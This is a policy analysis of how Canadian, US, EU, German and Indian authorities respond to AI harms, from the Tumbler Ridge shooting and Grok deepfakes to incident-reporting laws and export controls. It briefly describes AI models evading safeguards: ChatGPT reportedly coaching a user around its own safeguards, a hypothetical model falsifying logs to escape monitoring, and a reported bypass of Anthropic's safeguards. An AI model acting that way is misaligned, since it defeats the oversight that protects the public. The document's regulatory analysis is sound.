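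OpenAI had already arranged to meet provincial officials that week about opening an office in British Columbia. It met the province's minister of state for AI on the afternoon of the shooting and the premier's principal secretary the next day, a couple of hours after police named the shooter. Premier David Eby says the company raised no concerns at either meeting. On 12 February, OpenAI asked his office how to contact the RCMP, according to CFJC Today's *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented ‘horrific’ Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

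The Wall Street Journal revealed the ban on 20 February. Four days later the federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, and several cabinet colleagues met the company in Ottawa. The company brought no "substantial new safety measures", according to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026). Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures* (2026) reported that the ministers warned the next day that they would legislate if the company did not change quickly.

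O'Leary's letter of 26 February promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It also disclosed that OpenAI had loosened its police-referral criteria some months earlier, and that it would refer the June account under the new criteria. Apparently nobody had applied them to accounts the company had already banned. In March, Solomon told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to recheck every message flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

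British Columbia used the powers it had. Police sought orders to preserve evidence held by AI companies, according to a provincial government statement. On 3 March the chief coroner ordered an inquest under the provincial Coroners Act (BC Coroners Service, *Chief coroner’s statement on Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). The inquest will consider how online platforms and the police share information, but the coroner cannot compel OpenAI to take part (CFJC Today, *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). The inquest can only make recommendations.

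Victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April, and survivors filed 30 more in early September (The New York Times, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also apologised in April. The Government of British Columbia says it has hired lawyers in Vancouver and California to look for ways it could sue. The provincial attorney general, Niki Sharma, said on 28 April that she preferred federal rules, but that the province would look to follow Manitoba in making its own if Ottawa did not act (The Canadian Press, *Feds need to bring in social media and AI protections for kids*, 2026).

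Two days later Solomon said the government must see OpenAI's information before it could regulate. "Hard cases make bad laws," he said, according to *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* (iNFOnews.ca). The federal AI safety institute was still negotiating what the company would hand over, and the government had not decided whether its planned online harms bill would cover chatbots.

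That bill, C-34, came on 10 June, 120 days after the shooting, and it did cover chatbots. Sharma welcomed it but pointed out that it did not require companies to report violent content to the police, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

In September the magazine Mother Jones published some of the conversations. ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). Sharma then asked the federal government to hold AI companies accountable by changing the Criminal Code, which no province can do (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney replied that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but CityNews could not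 establish whether he meant C-34 or a separate law (*Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). On 5 December, C-34 was still in committee, with amendments due in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

### Should companies have to report chats to the police?

Eby wants a national threshold above which AI companies must tell the police, partly to protect them from privacy complaints when they do. Giansante compares AI companies with banks, which must report transactions linked to money laundering, and with health professionals, who must report patients who pose a serious threat. These comparisons are useful, but unlike a bank reporting a transaction that has taken place, an AI company would have to judge whether a person means what they type.

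Police capacity is another problem. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told CFJC Today that a reporting duty should be considered but that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10 million Canadians use a chatbot and ten of them are planning serious violence. An automated system catches nine of the ten but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users, or about 10,000 people. If every flag were reported, police would receive about 1,100 reports for each real case. If human reviewers first discarded 99% of the false alarms and kept eight of the nine real cases, police would receive 108 reports, about one in 13 of them real. The value of a reporting duty therefore depends on the quality of the review before it, and in June 2025 reviewers decided against a report.

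On the day the ministers met OpenAI, Owen and Hayes (2026), two McGill University researchers, urged the government in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* to regulate chatbots quickly by reviving its 2024 online harms bill and adding them to it. A regulator could then make companies assess risks, publish their safety plans and disclose when they call the police. Owen and Hayes advised against mandatory police reporting because they thought it would make companies disclose private conversations on a large scale and would work only once harm was imminent.

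The law professor Michael Geist shares their privacy concerns in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, but rejects the online harms bill as the remedy. The 2024 bill dealt with posts that reach a wide audience. It exempted private messages and did not require platforms to search for harmful content. The government had relied on both safeguards to show that the bill respected the Charter, Canada's bill of rights. Geist argues that a conversation with a chatbot resembles a private message, and that finding dangerous users would mean analysing everybody's conversations. He would start with a law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

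Both sides want transparency, and neither wants police reporting to come first. It is unclear whether a law could require more than transparency without making companies monitor private chats. OpenAI was already scanning conversations in 2025, so for its users a law would mostly affect what happens after the company flags a conversation. Geist's objection is stronger for companies that do not scan, since a broad duty might push them to start.

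Foreign law also limits what Canada can require. American companies generally may not share private conversations without a judge's permission, except in cases such as child exploitation images or an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026). A Canadian duty to report less urgent suspicions could conflict with that rule. An American proposal in the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* would have people review and refer only threats that are credible, specific and imminent. Under that proposal, OpenAI might still not have reported the June account, because it had judged the danger was not imminent.

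### What Bill C-34 would require

The text published by the Parliament of Canada does not create a duty to report. Section 17 instead requires a new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that somebody will kill or seriously injure another person. This is a lower threshold than OpenAI's old test of imminent planning.

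Some of the bill's other rules for chatbots are binding:

- If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure anyone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.
- The company must take adequate measures against the chatbot encouraging violence or posing as a licensed professional, as the invented psychiatrist on Character.AI did.
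- It must file a safety plan with the commission that includes its criteria, "if any", for contacting the police and the number of times it has done so.

The maximum fine is 5% of global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). The rules apply automatically only to services with more users than a threshold that cabinet has yet to set.

In theory, the bill leaves Geist's second safeguard in place, because section 12 states that the bill does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. But software must analyse what users write if a chatbot is to interrupt a user who expresses violent intentions. The bill's exemption for private messages covers social media and other online services, not chatbots. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that companies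 will take the safety plan as encouragement to send sensitive chats to the police. That seems plausible for a cautious company that faces large fines, although the bill sets no penalty for reporting too little.

Split jurisdiction would also affect how well the guidelines worked. They name the RCMP, but Ontario and Québec have provincial police and many cities have municipal forces. The RCMP would therefore have to pass on many of the reports quickly. Similarly, the bill can send a user to a crisis service, but mental health care is a provincial responsibility.

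### Where the time went

| Period | Length | Main reasons for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 to the shooting | About 8 months | OpenAI's judgement, and no law requiring a report |
| Shooting to ministers' meeting | 14 days | Ministers responded after a newspaper revealed the ban |
| Meeting to bill | 106 days | Federal caution and unsettled plans for the bill |
| Bill to 5 December | 178 days | Parliament's timetable |
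| After the bill passes | 12 to 18 months or more | Setting up the regulator |

The last figure comes from an opposition MP, who cited the government's own estimate in the House of Commons, according to *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026). If the bill passed in the spring of 2027, the commission might not issue its guidelines until 2028, two years or more after the shooting.

Divided power explains little of this, since Parliament could have passed a reporting law at any time and a country with a single government could have made the same choices. The government considered a police-reporting duty in 2021 but dropped it after heavy criticism. Its 2024 bill, which covered only social media, died before the 2025 election. Owen and Hayes suggest that ministers hesitated to regulate American companies during trade tensions. They also criticise the government for splitting online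 harms and AI between two federal departments with different timetables.

British Columbia's wait for Ottawa is the clearest example of a jurisdictional gap. The province could probably have written a reporting duty itself, since it already requires hospitals to tell the police about gunshot wounds. But it would be harder to enforce against a company in San Francisco, and a court might strike it down as criminal law. The province's preference for one national threshold was reasonable, because ten different ones would make it harder for companies to decide quickly. Still, the province spent the spring asking Ottawa to act when it had some power to act itself.

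The caution had some value, because a rule written in late February would probably have copied the 2021 proposal, which would have flooded the police with reports. But caution does not explain the whole delay. A narrower law requiring companies only to disclose their thresholds would have carried much less risk, and Geist was already asking for one, as were Owen and Hayes.

### Fake images: Grok in January 2026

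Governments moved faster on Grok's sexualised images. The table counts days from 23 December 2025, when X began adding the "Edit Image" button.

| Authority | First step | Days |
|---|---|---|
| India's IT ministry | 2 January: gave X 72 hours to report what it had done | 10 |
| European Commission, on behalf of Germany and other EU members | 8 January: ordered X to keep its documents | 16 |
| California's attorney general | 14 January: opened an investigation | 22 |
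| Canada's federal privacy commissioner | 15 January: opened a file | 23 |

India's central government acted first and Canada's federal commissioner last, a day after California. The legal powers each authority already had mattered more than whether it was national or state. India's ministry could threaten X with losing its protection from liability for what users post. Officials there said X then blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts. California had strengthened its law on sexual deepfakes from 1 January, and on 16 January its attorney general ordered xAI to stop making and distributing the images. Arizona also opened an investigation, and 35 attorneys general wrote jointly to the company later that month.

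The US Congress had already made it a federal crime, in the Take It Down Act of May 2025, to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. But the act gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a process to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. In January 2026, a victim in a state with weak laws could therefore go to the police about the person who posted an image, but could not yet use the federal removal rule against X.

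British Columbia also had a law that, since January 2024, has let residents ask an online tribunal to order the removal of an intimate image, including an altered one. In 2025 the tribunal fined X $100,000 after the company hid an image from users in Canada but left it visible elsewhere. A victim of Grok could have applied on the first day, without waiting for a government to investigate. But the tribunal deals with one image and one applicant at a time, and Grok was making hundreds of thousands of them a day.

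The first action by a government therefore came within ten days, but protection for everyone took longer. India's national government cut its removal deadline for intimate images from 24 hours to two, effective 20 February. The American 48-hour rule followed in May. Canada has proposed a 24-hour deadline in Bill C-34, which covers "deepfake sexual images", according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. If a platform ignored the deadline, the victim could complain to the new commission. Unless it dismissed the complaint at the outset, the commission would have to order the image blocked while it decided. The deadline would apply to Grok's public replies on X, but images made privately in the separate Grok app would fall under the looser duty on chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content.

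All these rules depend on somebody finding the picture and reporting it. Stopping the software from making it is quicker, as xAI's restrictions of 8 and 14 January showed. National governments, India's in particular, had begun pressing the company by then, so they may deserve some credit, but nobody outside the company knows how much.

### AI-assisted fraud

Fraud is harder to stop this way because the offender is not a company with a headquarters and a reputation. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call on which everyone else was a deepfake. AI also lets a small gang clone voices and write convincing messages in dozens of languages, so the gang can target victims in every state at once. The victims then report to different police forces.

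| Country | Reports in 2024 | Reported losses in 2024 | Money stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2.27 million cybercrime incidents | 228 billion rupees (about $2.7 billion) | At most a sixth of losses since 2021 |
| United States | 859,532 complaints to the FBI's centre | $16.6 billion | $562 million, about 3% of losses |
| Germany | 131,391 cybercrime cases within the country and 201,877 from abroad or an unknown place | – | – |

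None of these totals separates scams that used AI from the rest. The countries also count different things. Germany's total mostly covers attacks on computers and fraud committed through them, and leaves out much ordinary online fraud.

**India** has a national system for stopping stolen money that relies on state police. Anyone who has just lost money can call the number 1930, where state police staff enter the transaction into a system run by the national Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre. The system alerts the victim's bank, which traces the money to the next account, and each bank along the way holds whatever is left. The national government did not need power over the police, because it runs the system and the states run the police. By July 2025 the system had stopped about 55 billion rupees. Victims had reported losses of about 330 billion rupees between 2021 and the end of 2024,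 so it had stopped less than a sixth of losses once those in 2025 are included. Many victims have needed a court order to get the stopped money back.

Investigation is much weaker. Each state's police decide whether to open a formal case. In 2023 the national portal recorded about 1.6 million incidents, but police registered only 86,420 cybercrime cases, roughly one for every 18 incidents. A victim in Kerala may have sent money to an account in Rajasthan on the orders of a gang in Cambodia, and neither state's police have much reason to spend months on the case. In December 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the Central Bureau of Investigation to take on "digital arrest" scams, in which callers pose as police and keep victims on a video call until they pay. It also asked states that had withheld general consent to the bureau's work to grant it for these cases. The bureau could follow the money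 across state borders only after the court intervened.

**The United States** has one national complaint centre and thousands of state and local police agencies. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center passes complaints to FBI field offices and local forces, which decide what to pursue. A town's detectives can take a report, but they may struggle to get records from a bank in another state and can do little about a suspect abroad. The FBI's recovery team asks banks to freeze transfers, and it often succeeds when victims report within days. In 2024 it tried to stop $848 million in 3,020 cases, or one in 285 of all complaints, and froze 66% of the money.

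India's central system appears to stop a larger share of losses, though the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage because American banks and local police also stop payments that the FBI does not count. Some of the American problem also lies within the national government, where the Government Accountability Office found in 2025 that 13 agencies worked against scams without a common strategy.

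**Germany** leaves most police work, including the laws on preventing crime, to its states (Länder), while the Federal Criminal Police Office collects information and coordinates. If the same gang defrauds pensioners in Bremen, Saxony and Bavaria, one prosecutor can take over the linked cases, but someone has to notice the link first. Records are kept in separate systems, and a programme to join them has been under way since 2016.

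Software that searches several police databases at once could find such links, and Hesse has used a system from the American company Palantir since 2017. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Hesse's law on the system was unconstitutional as written and struck down a similar law in Hamburg. The court left room for automated analysis, but held that a law allowing broad searches must either limit them to concrete dangers to especially important interests, such as life or liberty, or restrict the data and methods the police may use. The loss of one pensioner's savings would rarely count as such a danger.

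The same constitutional limits would apply to a single national police law, but under federalism each Land that wanted such software had to legislate separately. Hesse changed its law in 2023, and Baden-Württemberg passed one only in late 2025. If a gang uses AI to commit crimes in all sixteen Länder, police in some of them can therefore use software to connect the crimes, while police in the others have to rely on an alert officer to notice the link.

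## Who is told when an advanced AI system fails, and who can stop it?

When a frontier model fails, engineers at the company that built it are usually the ones who notice, and governments depend on the company to tell them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, made California the first American state to require companies to report such failures to the government. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

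### What companies have to report

SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four events:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- The developer loses control of the model, and a person dies or is injured.
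- The model contributes materially to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. It must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and makes such a disaster materially more likely.

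Only the last of these can happen before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied a model's weights last night, SB 53 would not require the company to tell California until someone was hurt, although a warning would be most useful in the first hours. The law would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge shooting either, because OpenAI had not lost control of ChatGPT and the death toll was far below 50.

New York and Illinois adopted nearly the same definition. The table compares their laws with the EU's and with the nearest equivalents in Canada and India.

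| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | From 1 January 2027 |
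| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Critical safety incident | State emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm, or major disruption of infrastructure | Regulator in the country where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | Set by each country | In practice from December 2027 |
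| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Canada | No general AI duty; privacy breaches that risk significant harm | Federal privacy commissioner | As soon as feasible | $100,000 | Yes |
| India | No general AI duty; cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems | National computer emergency team | 6 hours | A year in prison, a fine or both | Since 2022 |

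In all three American states, a company that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This duty covers every frontier developer, but the fines in the table apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller company that failed to report would break the law without facing them.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments aligning it with California's law in March 2026, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Many of the duties in Illinois's law begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The reporting duty appears to begin in 2027, because the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety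 Measures Act* sets no later date for it.

An amendment to the EU AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and education, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the act's third chapter. The reporting duty, in *Article 73*, is in a later chapter and kept its start date of 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so it probably binds almost nobody before December 2027.

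India's six-hour deadline is the shortest in the table, but it is meant for attacks on computers, so it might not cover a model that misled its own developer with no outsider involved. The Indian government's AI guidelines of November 2025 propose a national database of AI incidents but no duty to contribute to it.

### One report's path through the United States

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 engineers in San Francisco find that a frontier model their company uses internally has been falsifying its activity logs to escape monitoring. Nobody has been hurt, but they conclude that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. The company must notify California by 16 March. If it also uses the model in its New York office, it must notify New York by 4 March. Otherwise it may not have to notify New York, because the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amendments, covers only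 models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

Companies file the Californian report through an online portal described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of Cal OES, the state's emergency office. Members of the public can use the portal too. A report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. Cal OES must review it, but SB 53 gives the office no power to make the company change or shut down the model.

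California's office may then pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but it has no duty or deadline to do so. It must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Illinois has almost the same rule. New York's office may share reports with any "other governmental entities", which plainly includes other states, while California's list does not clearly include them.

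No law therefore guarantees that Ohio or Texas will hear of the falsified logs. Their governments would depend on a federal agency, New York or the company to tell them. They could not get the reports through public records requests, because all three laws exempt them from disclosure. Each of the three states will publish anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

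The report could still reach Washington quickly. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security have representatives in California's cybersecurity centre, so an official there could pass it on to them. In the most urgent cases, the company might contact the FBI before any state, because the 24-hour rule lets it choose any appropriate authority. Employees who assess these risks can also go to a federal authority, and SB 53 forbids the company to punish them for it. All of these routes depend on somebody's judgement, and Congress has not required AI developers to report such incidents to a federal agency. Its 2022 law on cyberattacks concerns operators of critical infrastructure, so it is better suited to an attack on a hospital than to an AI model misleading its developer's staff.

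A warning could reach other states through existing networks, such as the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which state and local governments use to exchange warnings about cyberattacks. But SB 53 does not require Cal OES to use the center.

In the EU, a national regulator that receives a report under Article 73 must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted, and take appropriate measures within seven days. The American states instead rely on the company to file similar reports in several places. This takes the company little effort and works well for the states with such laws, but leaves out the other 47. A duty to share reports would close this gap, but a report may describe how a model got past its controls, and every additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

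If Congress or a federal agency sets an equivalent reporting standard, each of the three states can let companies follow it instead. New York would still require a copy of every report, but California would not, so Cal OES could know less than it does now.

### The export control order of 12 June 2026

None of the three state laws lets an official withdraw a model. From 2027, New York and Illinois will bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This resembles a licensing requirement, but the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. A state attorney general can ask a court to stop an unlawful product, as Pennsylvania's government did with Character.AI, but normally only to protect that state's residents.

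The US Commerce Department acted much faster in June 2026, under export control law. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models. The bypass reportedly gave users the models' full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Fable and Mythos models. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

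Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone worldwide. It said the weaknesses were minor and also present in other companies' models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The shutdown had lasted 19 days.

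The letter protected every state at once, so the time to first action and the time to full coverage were the same. This was partly an accident, because the letter did not restrict American citizens. A company that had already verified its users' nationality could have obeyed it while leaving the models available to most people in the United States. The letter also worked because Anthropic controlled the computers that ran the models. No such letter could recall a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

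The legal basis is doubtful. Commerce relied on its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against exports that might serve the military intelligence agencies of countries such as China and Russia. But Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export, and that a bill now in Congress would give it power over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. The models' reported hacking abilities did give the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but that worry supports controls on particular countries better than a worldwide rule that also covers users in countries like Canada. One customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims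 New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports wider concern among developers and their customers.

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government, including testing before release. An export order can deal with a flaw discovered after release, which that testing cannot. The export order also made this cooperation less voluntary. On 26 June, shortly after seeing Commerce act against a competitor, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis from October 2026 calls the result a licensing system in practice.

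Just Security argues that without broader safety rules, Commerce may only be able to issue one-off private orders like this one. The government did not publish the letter. States have no role in export control, so a state hospital or school district using Fable had no formal way to learn why it had lost the model or to ask for a day's notice. People in Halifax and Mumbai lost access just as suddenly, and their governments had no say.

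Canada has no law designed for ordering a general-purpose model off the market. India's central government can block a website or app without the states' agreement on grounds such as national security or public order, as it did with TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020. Such a block would keep most people in India from using a hosted chatbot, but it would not stop them from running a model already on their own computers.

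### Brussels, Bonn and the Länder

In the EU, only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, a power it has had since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test such a model itself, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a danger.

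If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can request that the company fix, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. One decision would cover all 27 member countries, including every German state. The company has a right to be heard first, and the act sets no deadline for a decision, so withdrawal would probably take longer than it did in Washington.

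The July amendment also gave the AI Office a larger role in supervising finished products, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Its new responsibilities mainly cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains that companies must report serious incidents directly to the AI Office where it alone is responsible. The same amendment banned systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if the maker has not built in adequate safeguards. The AI Office would probably apply that ban to an image tool like Grok's.

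Member countries supervise most other AI systems, and each had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025. Germany missed the deadline. In February 2026 its cabinet approved a bill that would make the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy, the main supervisor. The national financial regulator, BaFin, would supervise AI in banking. Authorities that already check regulated products would keep doing so, and many of these belong to the states (Länder).

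Under that arrangement, a recruitment tool from a Munich start-up would fall to the Federal Network Agency, and AI in an industrial machine to the Land inspectors who already check machines. The split makes sense because only the machines need local visits. It would work less well when a machine's fault lies in its software, because the inspectors would have the power to act but the Federal Network Agency would have most of the expertise. The bill tries to prevent this gap by setting up a centre at the agency to advise the other authorities.

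Oversight of AI used by the police was more disputed. The bill assigns it to an independent chamber inside the Federal Network Agency. In 2025, Germany's data protection commissioners, most of whom work for the Länder, objected that under the AI Act this work was meant for bodies like theirs. Their objection is somewhat persuasive in a federation, because a national agency would be checking how Land police forces use their software.

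A German regulator can also start action beyond Germany. If it finds that an AI system is dangerous, it can give the company at most 15 working days to correct or withdraw the system, and it must tell the Commission and the other member countries if the problem extends beyond Germany. If the company does nothing, the regulator can ban the system in Germany. If no other country or the Commission objects within three months, the other countries must restrict the system too. EU law lets countries share information quickly in an emergency, but restricting a system across the EU through national regulators can take months.

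### PHP2Shell: a warning that everyone received at once

AI can also cause an emergency while working as intended. In October 2026, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models to audit code found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws became known as PHP2Shell. The researchers reported them to PHP's developers, who released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*.

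Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. According to SC Media UK, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers by 26 October, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

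Five days passed between the fix and the first confirmed attacks. California's 15-day deadline would have run until 5 November, but SB 53 would not have applied, because the models did what the researchers wanted and nobody was hurt. The people who found the flaws gave the warning, and publishing the fix informed every government at the same time.

After that, each organisation had to protect itself. A town or school district that ran its own website could install the update, or take the site offline until it had, without permission from a state or national government. One that paid a hosting company had to wait for that company or press it to hurry. National agencies could do little more than warn and advise these organisations. In the United States, the federal cybersecurity agency can order federal civilian agencies to install a fix, but not states or towns. Germany's federal cybersecurity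 office is similarly limited because town halls fall under the states (Länder).

The number of local bodies still exposed to an attack depends heavily on how long they take, on average, to install an update. Suppose that each of the 13,000 American school districts ran one vulnerable site, and that their delays followed the same exponential pattern as in the earlier example of fifty states. With an average delay of *m* days, the share still exposed after *t* days is e^(−*t*/*m*). If districts took three days on average, about 19%, or 2,500, would still be exposed after five days. If they took ten days, about 61%, or 7,900, would be. Every district would have had the legal power to act on the first day, but the delay would depend on whether somebody there saw the warning and knew how to install the fix. A state could help most by watching for warnings and installing fixes for districts with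 no technical staff.

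## Would one national AI law be faster than many local ones?

From January 2027, three American states will require frontier developers to report their worst failures, and the other 47 will depend on someone else to tell them about those failures. One act of Congress could cover all 50 states on the same day. But Congress would have to pass it first, and so far states have passed the laws and Congress has debated whether to block them.

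### The case for one rule and the case for many

Matt Schruers runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, he complained of state laws that make websites check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also expects states to define AI products differently, and small firms to be hurt most by the confusion or pull out of some states.

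This argument is stronger when state rules conflict than when they only differ in strictness. In the second case, a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest. For example, if one state requires an incident report within 15 days and another within 72 hours, the company can send both the same report within 72 hours. The age-check laws are a real problem because there may be no single design that satisfies them all.

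CCIA also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the national government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. As Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out, the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of what state laws cost.

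Two other arguments that a national rule would be faster are that it leaves no state unprotected and that every report goes to one place. The case for many rules is that one state can act before the others, a mistake hurts only that state, and other states can copy what works. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who took part in the same debate, called the states "laboratories of democracy".

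The invented example of fifty states, each taking 60 days on average to act, helps to compare the two. Let the national government take *M* days on average, with the same kind of random delay. When both levels can act, full coverage takes *M* × (1 − *q*) days on average, where *q* is the chance that all fifty states act before the national government does:

*q* = product of *k* ÷ (*k* + 60/*M*), for *k* from 1 to 50

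If *M* is 300, *q* is 0.42, and full coverage takes 174 days.

| Who can act | First action (days) | Full coverage (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty states only | 1 | 270 |
| National government only, averaging 60 days | 60 | 60 |
| National government only, averaging 300 days | 300 | 300 |
| Both, with the national government averaging 300 days | 1 | 174 |

If the states take 60 days to act on average, a national government acting alone gives full coverage sooner than they do if its own average delay is below 270 days. Even a slow national government shortens the wait if the states remain free to act. If it bars them from acting and then takes 300 days to act itself, nobody has any protection during that time.

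States have copied each other's frontier-model laws fairly quickly. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and by June 2026 New York had matched it and Illinois's legislature had passed a similar bill. That is only three states, but the other 47 get some of SB 53's benefit because anyone can read the safety plans it requires companies to publish.

### Washington's attempts to stop state laws

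In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. Senators made the ban a condition for new broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Neither version contained national rules to replace the state ones.

Republican leaders in the House tried again that November, when they considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Alvarez (2025) in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" instead of fifty, according to Jung (2026) in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Congress passed the defence bill without preemption.

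Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a national broadband programme. The president cannot cancel a state law by order, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

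Pressure can work without legal force, though. Fiefia's Utah bill would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. The White House called the bill "unfixable", and Fiefia withdrew it early in 2026. He plans to reintroduce it next session. The administration also pressed legislators in Tennessee and Missouri over their states' AI bills.

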